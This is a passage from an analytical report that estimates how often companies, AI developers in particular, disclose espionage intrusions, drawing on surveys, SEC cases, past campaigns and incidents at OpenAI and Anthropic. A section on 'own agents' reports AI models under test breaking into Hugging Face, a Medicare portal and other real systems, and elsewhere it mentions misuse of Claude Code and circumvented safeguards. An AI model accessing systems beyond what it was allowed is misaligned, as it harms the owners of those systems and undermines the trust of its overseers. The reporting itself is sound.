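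Bitdefender's publications define the 55.2 per cent differently. The Polish edition of the full report, *Ocena stanu cyberbezpieczeństwa 2026* (2026), describes it as the share of all 1,200 respondents who had *ever* received such an instruction. Sussman, writing for the company, limits it to those with a breach in the past year, roughly half the sample. If Sussman is right, only about 28 per cent of all respondents had received the instruction.

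The survey counts people rather than intrusions, so someone told once to keep a breach confidential counts the same as someone told ten times, and *p* cannot be calculated from the results. A company that gave this instruction may have reported the breach later, or its lawyers may have known that no duty to report applied. Companies also normally tell staff not to discuss an incident while it is being investigated. An earlier survey suggests that some people don't follow the instruction. In 2023, 42 per cent of respondents had received it, but only 30 per cent said they had kept a breach confidential, according to Security Magazine's *Over 40% of cybersecurity teams told to keep breaches confidential* (2023).

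The apparent rise since 2023 is also doubtful. That year's survey covered just over 400 people at larger companies and included Spain instead of Singapore. Singapore's figure fell from 75.7 per cent in Bitdefender (2025) to 53 per cent in 2026, a suspiciously large change for one year. The surveys support the modest conclusion that pressure to stay quiet is common, even after the SEC rule and NIS2 took effect.

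In the 2026 survey, 24.5 per cent of respondents named the theft of intellectual property or industrial espionage among their organisation's three most serious incidents of the past year. If the same share of the roughly 7,300 US companies under the SEC rule had such an incident, about 1,800 companies would be affected each year. Yet companies made only three original Item 1.05 filings about state espionage in the rule's first two and a half years.

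The comparison is crude because many listed companies are smaller than those in the survey, some respondents may have reported suspicions rather than confirmed thefts, and the category could include employees who left with files as well as rival companies and criminals. But even if only one in 20 of those 1,800 companies had detected an intrusion by a foreign state, that would be about 90 intrusions a year, and the companies could lawfully keep them private if they judged the thefts immaterial.

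## Past espionage campaigns in which the victims can be counted

A few espionage campaigns allow a more direct count than surveys or insurance claims do. Spies often use the same tools against many companies, so when a government, a security firm or one of the victims exposes a campaign, the total number of victims sometimes becomes public. Outsiders can then compare that total with the number of companies that publicly disclosed their own intrusions.

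If a campaign had *V* victims and *S* of them disclosed the intrusion themselves, the self-disclosure share is *S* ÷ *V*. This differs from the disclosure rate, *p*, in two ways. An indictment that names every victim makes *p* 100 per cent for that campaign, even if no company chose to disclose. *V* may also include companies that knew nothing until the campaign became public, whereas *p* covers only detected intrusions. But if no outsider exposes a campaign, the public can learn of it only from the victims, so the self-disclosure share is a useful guide to *p* in those cases.

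### Operation Aurora

Google announced on January 12, 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. According to *A new approach to China* (2010), Google had detected the attack in mid-December, about four weeks earlier, and had since found that the hackers had targeted at least 20 other large companies. Security researchers named the campaign Operation Aurora. In March, Google (2010) said that more than 20 other US companies were victims, but did not name them.

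Google had reasons to disclose its intrusion that most victims of espionage lack. It had also found that outsiders were routinely getting into the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, and it cited the attacks when it decided to stop censoring its search results in China. A company that had lost only source code and wanted to continue selling in China would have had good reason not to disclose the theft.

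Adobe announced an attack on its own network the same day. If Google and Adobe were the only two of the 21 companies to disclose their attacks, the self-disclosure share was about 10 per cent. If three others also did, it was 24 per cent. The exact share is uncertain because there is no complete public list of the victims. Including Google inflates the share, because nobody could have counted the victims if it had stayed silent. Excluding Google, the share is 5 per cent (1 in 20) or 20 per cent (4 in 20) under the same assumptions.

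Some of the other victims may not have known about the attack when Google announced it. China Briefing's *Google Considers Pulling Out of China After Cyber Attacks* quotes Google as saying that it was still notifying them. They could also have gone public once notified, but by then Google had attracted most of the attention.

### The 2014 indictment

On May 19, 2014, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of five Chinese army officers for hacking between 2006 and 2014. The Department of Justice listed six victims: Alcoa, Allegheny Technologies, U.S. Steel, Westinghouse, the US subsidiaries of the German solar company SolarWorld, and the United Steelworkers union.

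Alcoa, Allegheny and U.S. Steel had shares listed in the United States, but none had told investors about the theft of trade secrets and other data (Claims Journal, 2014). Alcoa and Allegheny said the thefts were not material, while Attorney General Eric Holder called the loss of data significant. Both views could be right, because materiality depends only on importance to investors.

The other three victims had no US-listed shares, so the clearest result is that none of the three companies with a duty to US investors had disclosed the theft. The sample is tiny, though. Even if companies disclosed 63 per cent of such thefts, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the three would disclose (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

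Prosecutors also chose these victims from a much larger group. Keith Mularski, the FBI agent who led the investigation, said the same officers had hacked hundreds of other US companies, according to the Tribune-Review's *FBI investigator*. The indictment did not name those companies, which may have differed from the six in how much they lost or how willing they were to help prosecutors.

### SolarWinds

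In 2020, hackers whom US officials linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to Orion, network-management software made by the US company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers downloaded the update, but the hackers went further into the networks of only a small number of them. The security firm FireEye exposed the campaign in December 2020, after the hackers had broken into its own network.

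The White House's top cybersecurity official, Anne Neuberger, said the SolarWinds hack had hit at least nine government agencies and about 100 private companies, according to *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021). In May 2021, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimated that the hackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through its Orion software. The White House figure also included companies that were hacked by other means, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SolarWinds Says Russian Group Likely Took Data During Cyber Attack*. In the first days, FireEye's chief executive had suggested a total of 50 organisations, according to CRN's *Here Are 24 Reported Victims Of The SolarWinds Hack (So Far)*.

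*Wide-ranging SolarWinds probe sparks fear in Corporate America* (Bing, Prentice and Menn, 2021) reported that the public knew the names of only about two dozen affected companies nine months after the campaign was revealed. That is about 24 per cent of the White House's figure of 100 companies, or 48 per cent if the true total was 50.

The share of companies that disclosed on their own must be lower, because journalists and researchers identified some of the two dozen. For example, a Wall Street Journal analysis identified Cisco, VMware, Intel and Nvidia as infected, and all four confirmed to the newspaper that they had received the malicious update, according to TechTarget. The hackers did not necessarily go further at every company that received the update, so some of the two dozen may not be among the 100.

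The security company Netresec identified 23 targets from records of the internet addresses that infected computers had looked up, and spent a week contacting them. *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* reports that many already seemed to know they had been targeted, though they might not have told the public.

Listed companies often mentioned the campaign in SEC filings without admitting that it had affected them. Bing and colleagues reviewed scores of filings and found that most of those mentioning SolarWinds used it only as an example of what might happen to the company. Sana Biotech, by contrast, told investors that the hackers had got into its systems and that it was still investigating whether they had taken confidential information.

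### The SEC's questions to victims

In June 2021 the SEC began writing to companies it believed the campaign had affected. It wanted to know whether they had told investors enough and whether anyone had traded on the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Investigating Companies’ Handling of SolarWinds Attack* (2021). Bing and colleagues reported that hundreds of companies received letters.

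The SEC offered a limited amnesty. Its staff would not recommend action over a company's SolarWinds disclosures if the company answered the SEC's questions and first corrected any failure to disclose. To qualify, a company that had installed the infected software also had to describe its "other compromises", which the SEC (2021) defined as any access by outside hackers lasting more than 24 hours, whether or not it was material. Bing and colleagues report that this question covered compromises since October 2019. The amnesty did not cover these other intrusions.

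Companies therefore had to tell the SEC's enforcement staff about intrusions they had kept private, lawfully or not, with no promise of protection. A consultant to dozens of the companies told Bing and colleagues that "most companies have had unreported breaches since then", though this is one person's impression. The answers to the letters would have shown how many detected intrusions these companies had kept quiet, but the SEC treated the investigation as confidential, so outsiders could not use the answers to estimate *p*.

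The amnesty seems to have produced few public admissions. Bing and colleagues counted only about two dozen known victims in September 2021, after the SEC had sent two rounds of letters. Companies that considered their intrusions immaterial had nothing to correct, and others may have needed more time.

### Four settlements

On October 22, 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four companies that the hackers had breached. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the announcement. Unisys, Avaya and Check Point had learned of the intrusions in 2020, and Mimecast in 2021.

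| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC objected to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Intrusions were a hypothetical risk | It knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | Hackers had read a limited number of emails | They had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | General risks, in almost the same words as in earlier years | It had found two infected servers and signs that hackers had moved through its network | $995,000 |
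| Mimecast | Hackers had got in and taken some code | It did not describe the type of code or how many encrypted credentials they had reached | $990,000 |

Holland & Knight's *Undeterred by the SolarWinds Storm* (2024) notes that Unisys and Check Point had not publicly disclosed their intrusions. The SEC charged them over the risk descriptions that all listed companies have to publish, not over their failure to announce the intrusions. It argued that general warnings were misleading when the company knew it had already been a victim. Unisys's larger penalty also covered weak procedures for deciding what to disclose.

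In December 2023, three years after finding the infected servers, Check Point said that the hackers had reached only a limited testing environment and that it had considered the intrusion immaterial, according to TipRanks' *Check Point provided certain information to SEC related to SolarWinds hack*. It was already discussing a settlement with the SEC, so the investigation probably prompted the statement. The SEC described Unisys's intrusions almost four years after Unisys learned of them.

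### The suit against SolarWinds

In its October 2023 suit, the SEC alleged that SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, had misled investors about the company's security both before and after the attack. According to Jenner & Block's *The SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud*, the SEC alleged that when executives announced the attack in a December 2020 Form 8-K, they left out earlier attacks on customers through the same weakness in Orion.

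In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the judge held that the company's December 2020 filings were not misleading and that the law on accounting controls did not extend to cybersecurity. The SEC could continue only with claims about a security statement that SolarWinds had published before the attack.

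The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed to a settlement in principle. On November 20 the SEC instead dropped the case and cannot bring the same claims again. According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the dismissal agreement does not explain what had changed since July.

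### What enforcement did to the incentive to disclose

The settlements gave listed companies a reason to stop describing intrusions as hypothetical. But a company can do that by adding a sentence acknowledging past intrusions, without saying when they happened, who was responsible or what the intruders took. Investors would then know slightly more, but the intrusions would still not appear in a count of public cases.

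Partial disclosure did not clearly reduce what companies paid either. Avaya and Mimecast, which had told investors something about their intrusions, paid almost the same as Check Point, which had said nothing specific. A cautious lawyer could conclude that a company should describe an intrusion fully or not at all.

The penalties for not disclosing were also small and rare. Unisys and Check Point together paid just under $5 million. About 76 of the White House's 100 companies were still unknown to the public in September 2021, and $5 million spread over those 76 is about $66,000 each. Many were probably private and not subject to these rules, but even if only 19 were listed, the average would be about $263,000. In the share-price study that the SEC cited when it adopted the 2023 rule, companies that announced a cyberattack lost an average of $495 million in market value. The study covered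 different companies, and an investigation also brings legal fees, but the difference is still very large.

The 2024 ruling in the SolarWinds case makes it somewhat safer to announce an attack early, because the court accepted a filing that left out details the SEC wanted. The dismissal of the case also makes it safer to stay silent, because it suggests that the SEC is less eager to sue over cybersecurity disclosures. The dismissal probably matters more when nobody outside the company knows about a theft, since a company that files nothing doesn't need protection for what it says in a filing.

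### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese hackers who broke into US telecoms companies. They may have reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The Wall Street Journal reported in early October 2024 that AT&T and Verizon were among the victims. The intrusions may have begun as early as autumn 2023, according to TechRadar's *Salt Typhoon attacks may have hit more US firms than previously thought*.

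The White House then released a total without naming the companies. It counted eight in early December, as Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Breached Eight US Telecom Providers, White House Says* (2024) reported, and nine by December 27. The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets* reports that the ninth was discovered only after the government told telecoms firms what to look for.

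None of the nine is known to have announced its intrusion before the Journal's report. AT&T and Verizon first acknowledged theirs in late December, about 12 weeks later, according to Tech Monitor. SC Media's *Another US telco breached by Salt Typhoon as AT&T, Verizon acknowledge compromise* reported that both said they had already removed the hackers. Lumen also confirmed that the hackers had got in. The Journal named three more companies, Charter, Consolidated Communications and Windstream, which declined to comment to Lyons.

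T-Mobile is harder to classify. It said publicly in November that it had seen suspicious activity resembling Salt Typhoon's and had expelled the intruders before they reached customer data, according to Fortune (2024). PhoneArena's *U.S. officials add another telecom company to list of networks hacked* (2024) reports that T-Mobile later said it was not the ninth company. The White House may still have counted it among the first eight.

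Three or four of the nine companies (33 to 44 per cent) therefore acknowledged the intrusions themselves, all after the first news reports. If the Journal's names match the White House's list, six or seven (67 to 78 per cent) were publicly identified in some way. These shares apply only to the December 2024 count. In August 2025 the FBI said that Salt Typhoon had hit at least 200 American companies.

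The share of carriers that disclosed their own intrusions is high partly because journalists had already named them, so they had little to gain by refusing to confirm the reports.

### Comparing the rates

| Campaign | Victims counted | Victims that spoke for themselves | Rough self-disclosure share | Who revealed the others | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | At least 21 | Google, Adobe and perhaps a few more | 10–24% | Google gave a total | No complete list of victims |
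| 2014 indictment | 3 listed companies | None | 0% (up to 63% is statistically plausible) | US prosecutors | Very few cases, chosen by prosecutors |
| SolarWinds | About 100 | At least FireEye, at most about 24 | 1–24% (up to 48% if there were 50 victims) | Journalists, researchers and the SEC | How many of the 24 spoke before others named them |
| Salt Typhoon | 9 | 3 or 4, all after press reports | 33–44% | Journalists; the White House gave a total | Early count, and T-Mobile's status |

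The shares would be much lower if they counted only companies that disclosed while the campaign was still secret. Only Google, Adobe and FireEye seem to have done so, about 2 per cent of the roughly 133 victims in the table. That figure understates willingness to disclose, because most SolarWinds victims learned of the campaign from FireEye and had no chance to disclose it first.

The disclosure rates measured after a campaign became public probably overstate how often a company discloses an intrusion that only it knows about. Once other victims have come forward, a company loses less by disclosing, can blame a skilled foreign state or a faulty supplier, and faces questions from reporters. A plausible disclosure rate for a lone victim that has detected a spy is therefore between 2 per cent and about a third, more likely in the lower half of that range. The same range is a starting point for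 AI companies, although their circumstances differ.

These campaigns are not a random sample, because the best-hidden campaigns and their victims are missing. A spy who breaks into 100 companies is more likely to make a mistake that someone notices than one who breaks into a single company. If the known campaigns were easier to notice than the rest, they probably also led to more public disclosure, because more outsiders had evidence of them.

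Undetected intrusions push the estimate the other way. In an invented example, spies break into 100 companies, 40 never find out, and 24 speak publicly. The self-disclosure share is 24 per cent of all victims, but 40 per cent of the 60 that knew. A company counts as having detected the intrusion once the government contacts it. Neither the White House nor Google published how many victims already knew, so nobody can make this correction for the real campaigns.

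Most of these cases are also old. Google disclosed its intrusion before the SEC issued its 2011 guidance on cybersecurity, and the SolarWinds intrusions came three years before Item 1.05 took effect. Microsoft and HPE's filings of January 2024 suggest that the new rule made some victims of espionage more willing to disclose it, but Salt Typhoon suggests that the change was limited. The large carriers were subject to the rule throughout 2024, yet Debevoise's and edgar.tools' counts of Item 1.05 filings include none from that year in which a carrier blamed a foreign state. AT&T's July filing about stolen call records concerned a theft by criminals.

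## Known intrusions at AI companies and how each became public

About a dozen intrusions at AI companies and their close suppliers are publicly known, few enough to examine how each became public. The best documented case of a company not disclosing an intrusion is OpenAI's in 2023.

### The hacker in OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times first reported the intrusion on July 4, 2024, and The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The Times's sources, two people who knew about the incident and spoke anonymously, said the hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology but did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI.

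ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the hacker apparently got no training data, algorithms, results or customer data. The hacker may still have learned how some algorithms work, because researchers often explain a new method when they discuss it.

OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and also told the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency either. As far as they knew, the hacker was acting alone and not for a foreign state, so they did not think national security was at risk.

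The first reason closely follows the law, which mostly requires notice when an intruder takes personal data. The second reason is weaker. The Times article does not explain how the executives reached their belief about the hacker. Identifying who is behind a quiet intrusion is hard, and the FBI can compare one case with others that a single company never sees. OpenAI relied on a judgement about the hacker's identity without consulting the agency best placed to check it. A private individual could also have sold the material to a government later.

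If the executives were right, though, the best-known example of an AI company hiding an intrusion was not state espionage. The example shows that OpenAI was willing to keep a theft of research private, but not that it would have done the same if it had suspected a foreign government. Its stated reasoning suggests it might have called the FBI in that case.

Some employees, less reassured than the executives, worried that China or another foreign adversary could steal OpenAI's technology in the same way, and they questioned how seriously the company took security. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets.

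OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company had dismissed him for leaking other information but that its real motive was political. He alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the Times reported it. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She said the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said the company had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT.

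These replies defended OpenAI's security but did not describe the intrusion, and ITPro noted that the company had not confirmed it. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from two anonymous people. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told ITPro there was a strong possibility that the intrusion had happened "and is not the only one", but he offered no evidence of others.

OpenAI told its whole staff about the intrusion at the staff meeting, but the press did not report it until about 15 months later, during a public dispute between the company and a former employee. If only a few executives, lawyers and investigators know about an intrusion, and none of them has fallen out with the company, it could stay private for much longer.

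### Outsiders using Anthropic's Mythos

Journalists also revealed a more recent case, at Anthropic. In April 2026, the company announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it could enable serious cyberattacks. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had been using the model regularly since.

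SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's anonymous source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating.

According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, one member of the group already had some access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group combined this with information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a supplier that makes AI training data. A breach at a supplier can therefore expose a company even if its own network is secure.

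Anthropic later described what may be the same incident in a Risk Report published on August 14, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). After an outsider tipped it off in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. The contractors had used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to its report, nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

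Both accounts involve contractors, Mythos and April 2026, but neither Bloomberg's story nor The Next Web's confirms that they describe the same incident. If they do, the press revealed it first and Anthropic added the details almost four months later. Otherwise, two groups got unauthorised access to Anthropic's models that spring, and journalists learned of only one of them at the time.

The contractors' access lasted several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outsider, which suggests it might miss a quieter intruder. Commenting on the forum group, Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), argued that if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, the company should have had excellent monitoring for unusual activity. He took the failure as a reason to doubt the claim, but Mythos could have been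 dangerous even if the monitoring was poor.

Lindner, another security specialist, went further in Fortune (2026), arguing that if members of a random online forum could get into Mythos, China already had. This is a guess. The forum members apparently benefited from one person's contract work, and a foreign agency would have needed an equivalent way in. Access through Anthropic's servers is also much less valuable to a spy than a copy of the weights, because Anthropic can cut off that access.

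Anthropic told The Next Web's readers more than any rule seems to have required, and the company says it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. But it still withheld some information. It had its Claude model review the draft and published the criticisms, one of which was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident it could have described in general terms. That incident concerned the behaviour of its models, so it may not have been an intrusion.

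### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In October 2026, news emerged that a security startup called Cathedral had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours. They reached sales, human resources and IT systems, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

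AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that Cathedral could see meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed some data, including customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research. If Anthropic is right about the rules, at least part of the access was unauthorised and the episode counts as an intrusion.

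Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off the access the same day. This is better evidence of detection than the contractor case, although it is unclear from the statement how much Anthropic missed. A spy would probably have worked more slowly and tried harder to avoid notice.

Cathedral had good reasons to report the flaw it found, whereas a spy would have told nobody. It used Anthropic's channel for outside researchers, according to the Japanese edition of the same story, AiSeek's *12時間足らずで内部システムへのアクセス経路を発見、Anthropic「顧客との会話やモデルに影響なし」* (2026), and the bounty programme offered a reward. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Cathedral as linked to DOGE, the US government efficiency programme that Musk once led. Cathedral also wants to sell AI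 security tools to governments and companies, and breaking into a famous AI company is good advertising for them.

The Slack messages that Cathedral reached resemble what the 2023 hacker wanted from OpenAI's internal forum. AiSeek does not say whether they included any research, but staff conversations at an AI developer can be valuable even when the model weights are safe.

### Break-ins by the companies' own agents

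Some recent intrusions started inside AI companies. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that during testing one of its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was responsible for this intrusion and made it public, but an intelligence agency would be very unlikely to disclose its own.

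OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and on July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests but had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It therefore had records of the incidents but did not know about them until it investigated. Keeping one intrusion secret can thus prevent others from being detected.

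An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The victim was not an AI company, but the case shows that about three months can pass before a government learns of a breach of its own system.

### Leaks and insiders

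AI companies can also lose secrets without an intrusion. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally made close to 3,000 files public, including a draft blog post about Mythos. Days later, it leaked about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the cause was human error, "not a security breach". Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the tool's source code had also leaked just over a year earlier, and that the new leak gave competitors a detailed list of unreleased features.

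A rival could have learned as much from those files as from a successful break-in. But anyone could find them, and once journalists did, Anthropic had no realistic chance of keeping the leak private. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to the internet and published the discovery. Accidents like these almost always become public if an outsider notices them, so we can infer little from them about how often companies disclose thefts that outsiders can't see.

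Theft by employees who were allowed to see the secrets is also not usually called an intrusion, but the clearest case of AI espionage on the public record is of this kind. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, in March 2024 with copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking trade secrets before a planned move to OpenAI. Both cases became public through the courts. Prosecutors can make a case public this way much more easily when the suspect is an employee in California rather than a hacker abroad.

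No intrusion targeting research at Google DeepMind or Meta's AI teams appears to be public. Both belong to very large companies, which could more easily judge such a theft immaterial.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's plan to sell shares gave it a legal reason to describe past incidents. It publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, the day reports of Cathedral's entry appeared. About 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

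*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the passages on China in Anthropic's IPO filing, including those on a past attack by Chinese state-supported hackers and past attempts to copy Anthropic's models. *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (Radar Digital, 2026) and *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) describe other past events mentioned in the filing.

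| What the S-1 reports | Already public? | Break-in at Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| In September 2025, Chinese state-supported hackers used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, with a few successes | Yes, since November 2025 | No, they misused its product |
| Outsiders have tried to copy or extract its models | Yes, US agencies also described this in 2026 | Not necessarily, since some used ordinary access |
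| People have got around its safeguards against misuse | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Four of its models accessed outside systems during security tests | Apparently, in July and August 2026 | No, the models entered other organisations' systems |
| It delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect weights from theft | Apparently not | No, this was a precaution |

None of these is a previously secret intrusion into Anthropic's own network. Anthropic could still have had one that it judged immaterial or failed to detect.

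Anthropic wrote that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The SEC penalised Unisys and Check Point for describing intrusions as a general or hypothetical risk when both companies had already found hackers in their systems. Anthropic avoided that mistake by saying that its safeguards had already been circumvented. But its statement concerns misuse of its models rather than hackers in its network, and it gives no number, date or attacker.

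According to Zhou, Anthropic also describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage. The training delay disclosed in the filing shows how much Anthropic was willing to give up to prevent a theft. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls the filing perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company planning to go public, so a reader might suspect that an attack prompted the delay.

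Anthropic had already given a less dramatic explanation for its wider security effort in its August statement. It said its security team had concluded by early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic's own use of AI agents had outgrown its traditional controls. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers stopped training models to work on safeguards and security. It also cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, and improved its ability to detect unexpected activity on its machines. A company could do all this without having found a spy, but the last change suggests that an intruder before April 2026 would have had a better chance of going unnoticed.

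Companies have also changed their views of how harmful a theft would be. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned the company's latest technology. Two years later, Anthropic was delaying a new model to prevent that kind of theft. A company that detected a theft of research in 2023 could have sincerely considered it unimportant, but might judge the same theft differently today.

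### Counting the routes

On May 31, 2024, Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access earlier that week to secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that users had stored on its platform. It told users to replace them and notified the police and data protection authorities. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a suspected Chinese group had sent its employees emails carrying malicious software, and that its security systems had blocked the emails sent to work accounts. The attempt was serious, but it is not known to have led to an intrusion.

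The table combines these with the cases above and four described earlier: Microsoft, Mixpanel, TanStack and Fireworks.

| Company and date | Attacker | What the attacker reached | Delay before the public knew | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Believed to be a private individual | Staff discussions of its technology | About 15 months after the staff meeting | Press leak |
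| Microsoft, November 2023 | Russian state hackers | Staff email, later source code | 7 days after detection | Legal duty (SEC filing) |
| Hugging Face, May 2024 | Unknown | Users' stored secrets | Days after detection | Choice |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Suspected Chinese group | No known access | Unclear | Choice |
| Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier, November 2025 | Unknown | Names and email addresses of OpenAI's users | 17 days after Mixpanel's discovery | Choice |
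| Anthropic, April 2026 (forum) | Members of an online forum | Use of Mythos | Under three weeks after access began | Press leak |
| Anthropic, April 2026 (contractors) | Contractors at data-labelling companies | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | About four months after the tip, unless this is the forum case | Choice |
| OpenAI, 2026 (TanStack) | Unknown | Keys that prove its apps are genuine | Unclear | Choice |
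| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An OpenAI model under test | Hugging Face's systems | Under a month | Choice, by OpenAI |
| Fireworks, October 2026 | Criminals | Billing data and credentials, then customer data | Under two months | Choice |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Cathedral | Sales, HR and IT data | Unclear | Outside researcher |

Of these 11 cases, seven became public mainly through voluntary disclosure, two through press leaks, one through an outside researcher and one through legally required disclosure. If the two April cases at Anthropic are the same intrusion, the total is ten, with six disclosed voluntarily. Prosecutors revealed none of them. Some cases fit more than one category, and the list is probably incomplete, especially for small suppliers.

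The one case listed under "legal duty" is doubtful. Microsoft used the SEC's form for material incidents, but it had not decided that the incident was material, so the rule may not yet have required the filing. The law may also have contributed to three of the disclosures listed as choices: Hugging Face in 2024, Mixpanel and Fireworks. Each involved other people's data or credentials, which privacy laws or contracts may have covered. A legal duty therefore helped make between zero and four of the 11 cases public.

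Most of the companies also had limited choice about disclosing. In four of the seven cases, customers or users had to change passwords, update software or watch for fake messages, so the company could hardly protect them without telling them. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have announced the intrusion itself. An outsider had tipped off Anthropic about its contractors. Only the failed phishing of OpenAI's staff seems to have left the company free to say nothing at little risk, and that case reflected well on OpenAI's security.

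The 2023 OpenAI intrusion is the only one of the 11 in which the attacker is known to have taken a developer's own research and nothing belonging to customers. It is also the one the company tried to keep private, and it took the longest to become public.

State espionage is rarer still, and the list contains no confirmed case of a foreign government breaking into an AI developer and stealing its AI research. Microsoft initially found no sign that the Russian intruders in its network had reached its AI systems, and the suspected Chinese phishing of OpenAI apparently failed.

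One leaked case says very little about how many did not leak. Suppose a company that keeps a theft of research private has a one in four chance of seeing it leak. If *n* companies have each kept one such theft private, the chance that exactly one leaks is

*n* × 0.25 × 0.75ⁿ⁻¹

If each theft independently had a one in four chance of leaking, the chance of exactly one leak would be 25 per cent for one theft, 42 per cent for four and 19 per cent for ten. The one in four figure is invented, but it makes a single leak nearly as likely if AI companies have hidden ten thefts as if OpenAI's was the only one.

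## How much of the missing record is undisclosed rather than undetected

The public list of intrusions at AI companies is short partly because the companies keep some quiet and partly because they never notice others. The share of each depends mainly on how good the companies are at detecting spies. Nobody has measured that directly, but the evidence suggests that more state espionage against AI companies goes undetected than is detected but kept quiet.

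### The formula for the split

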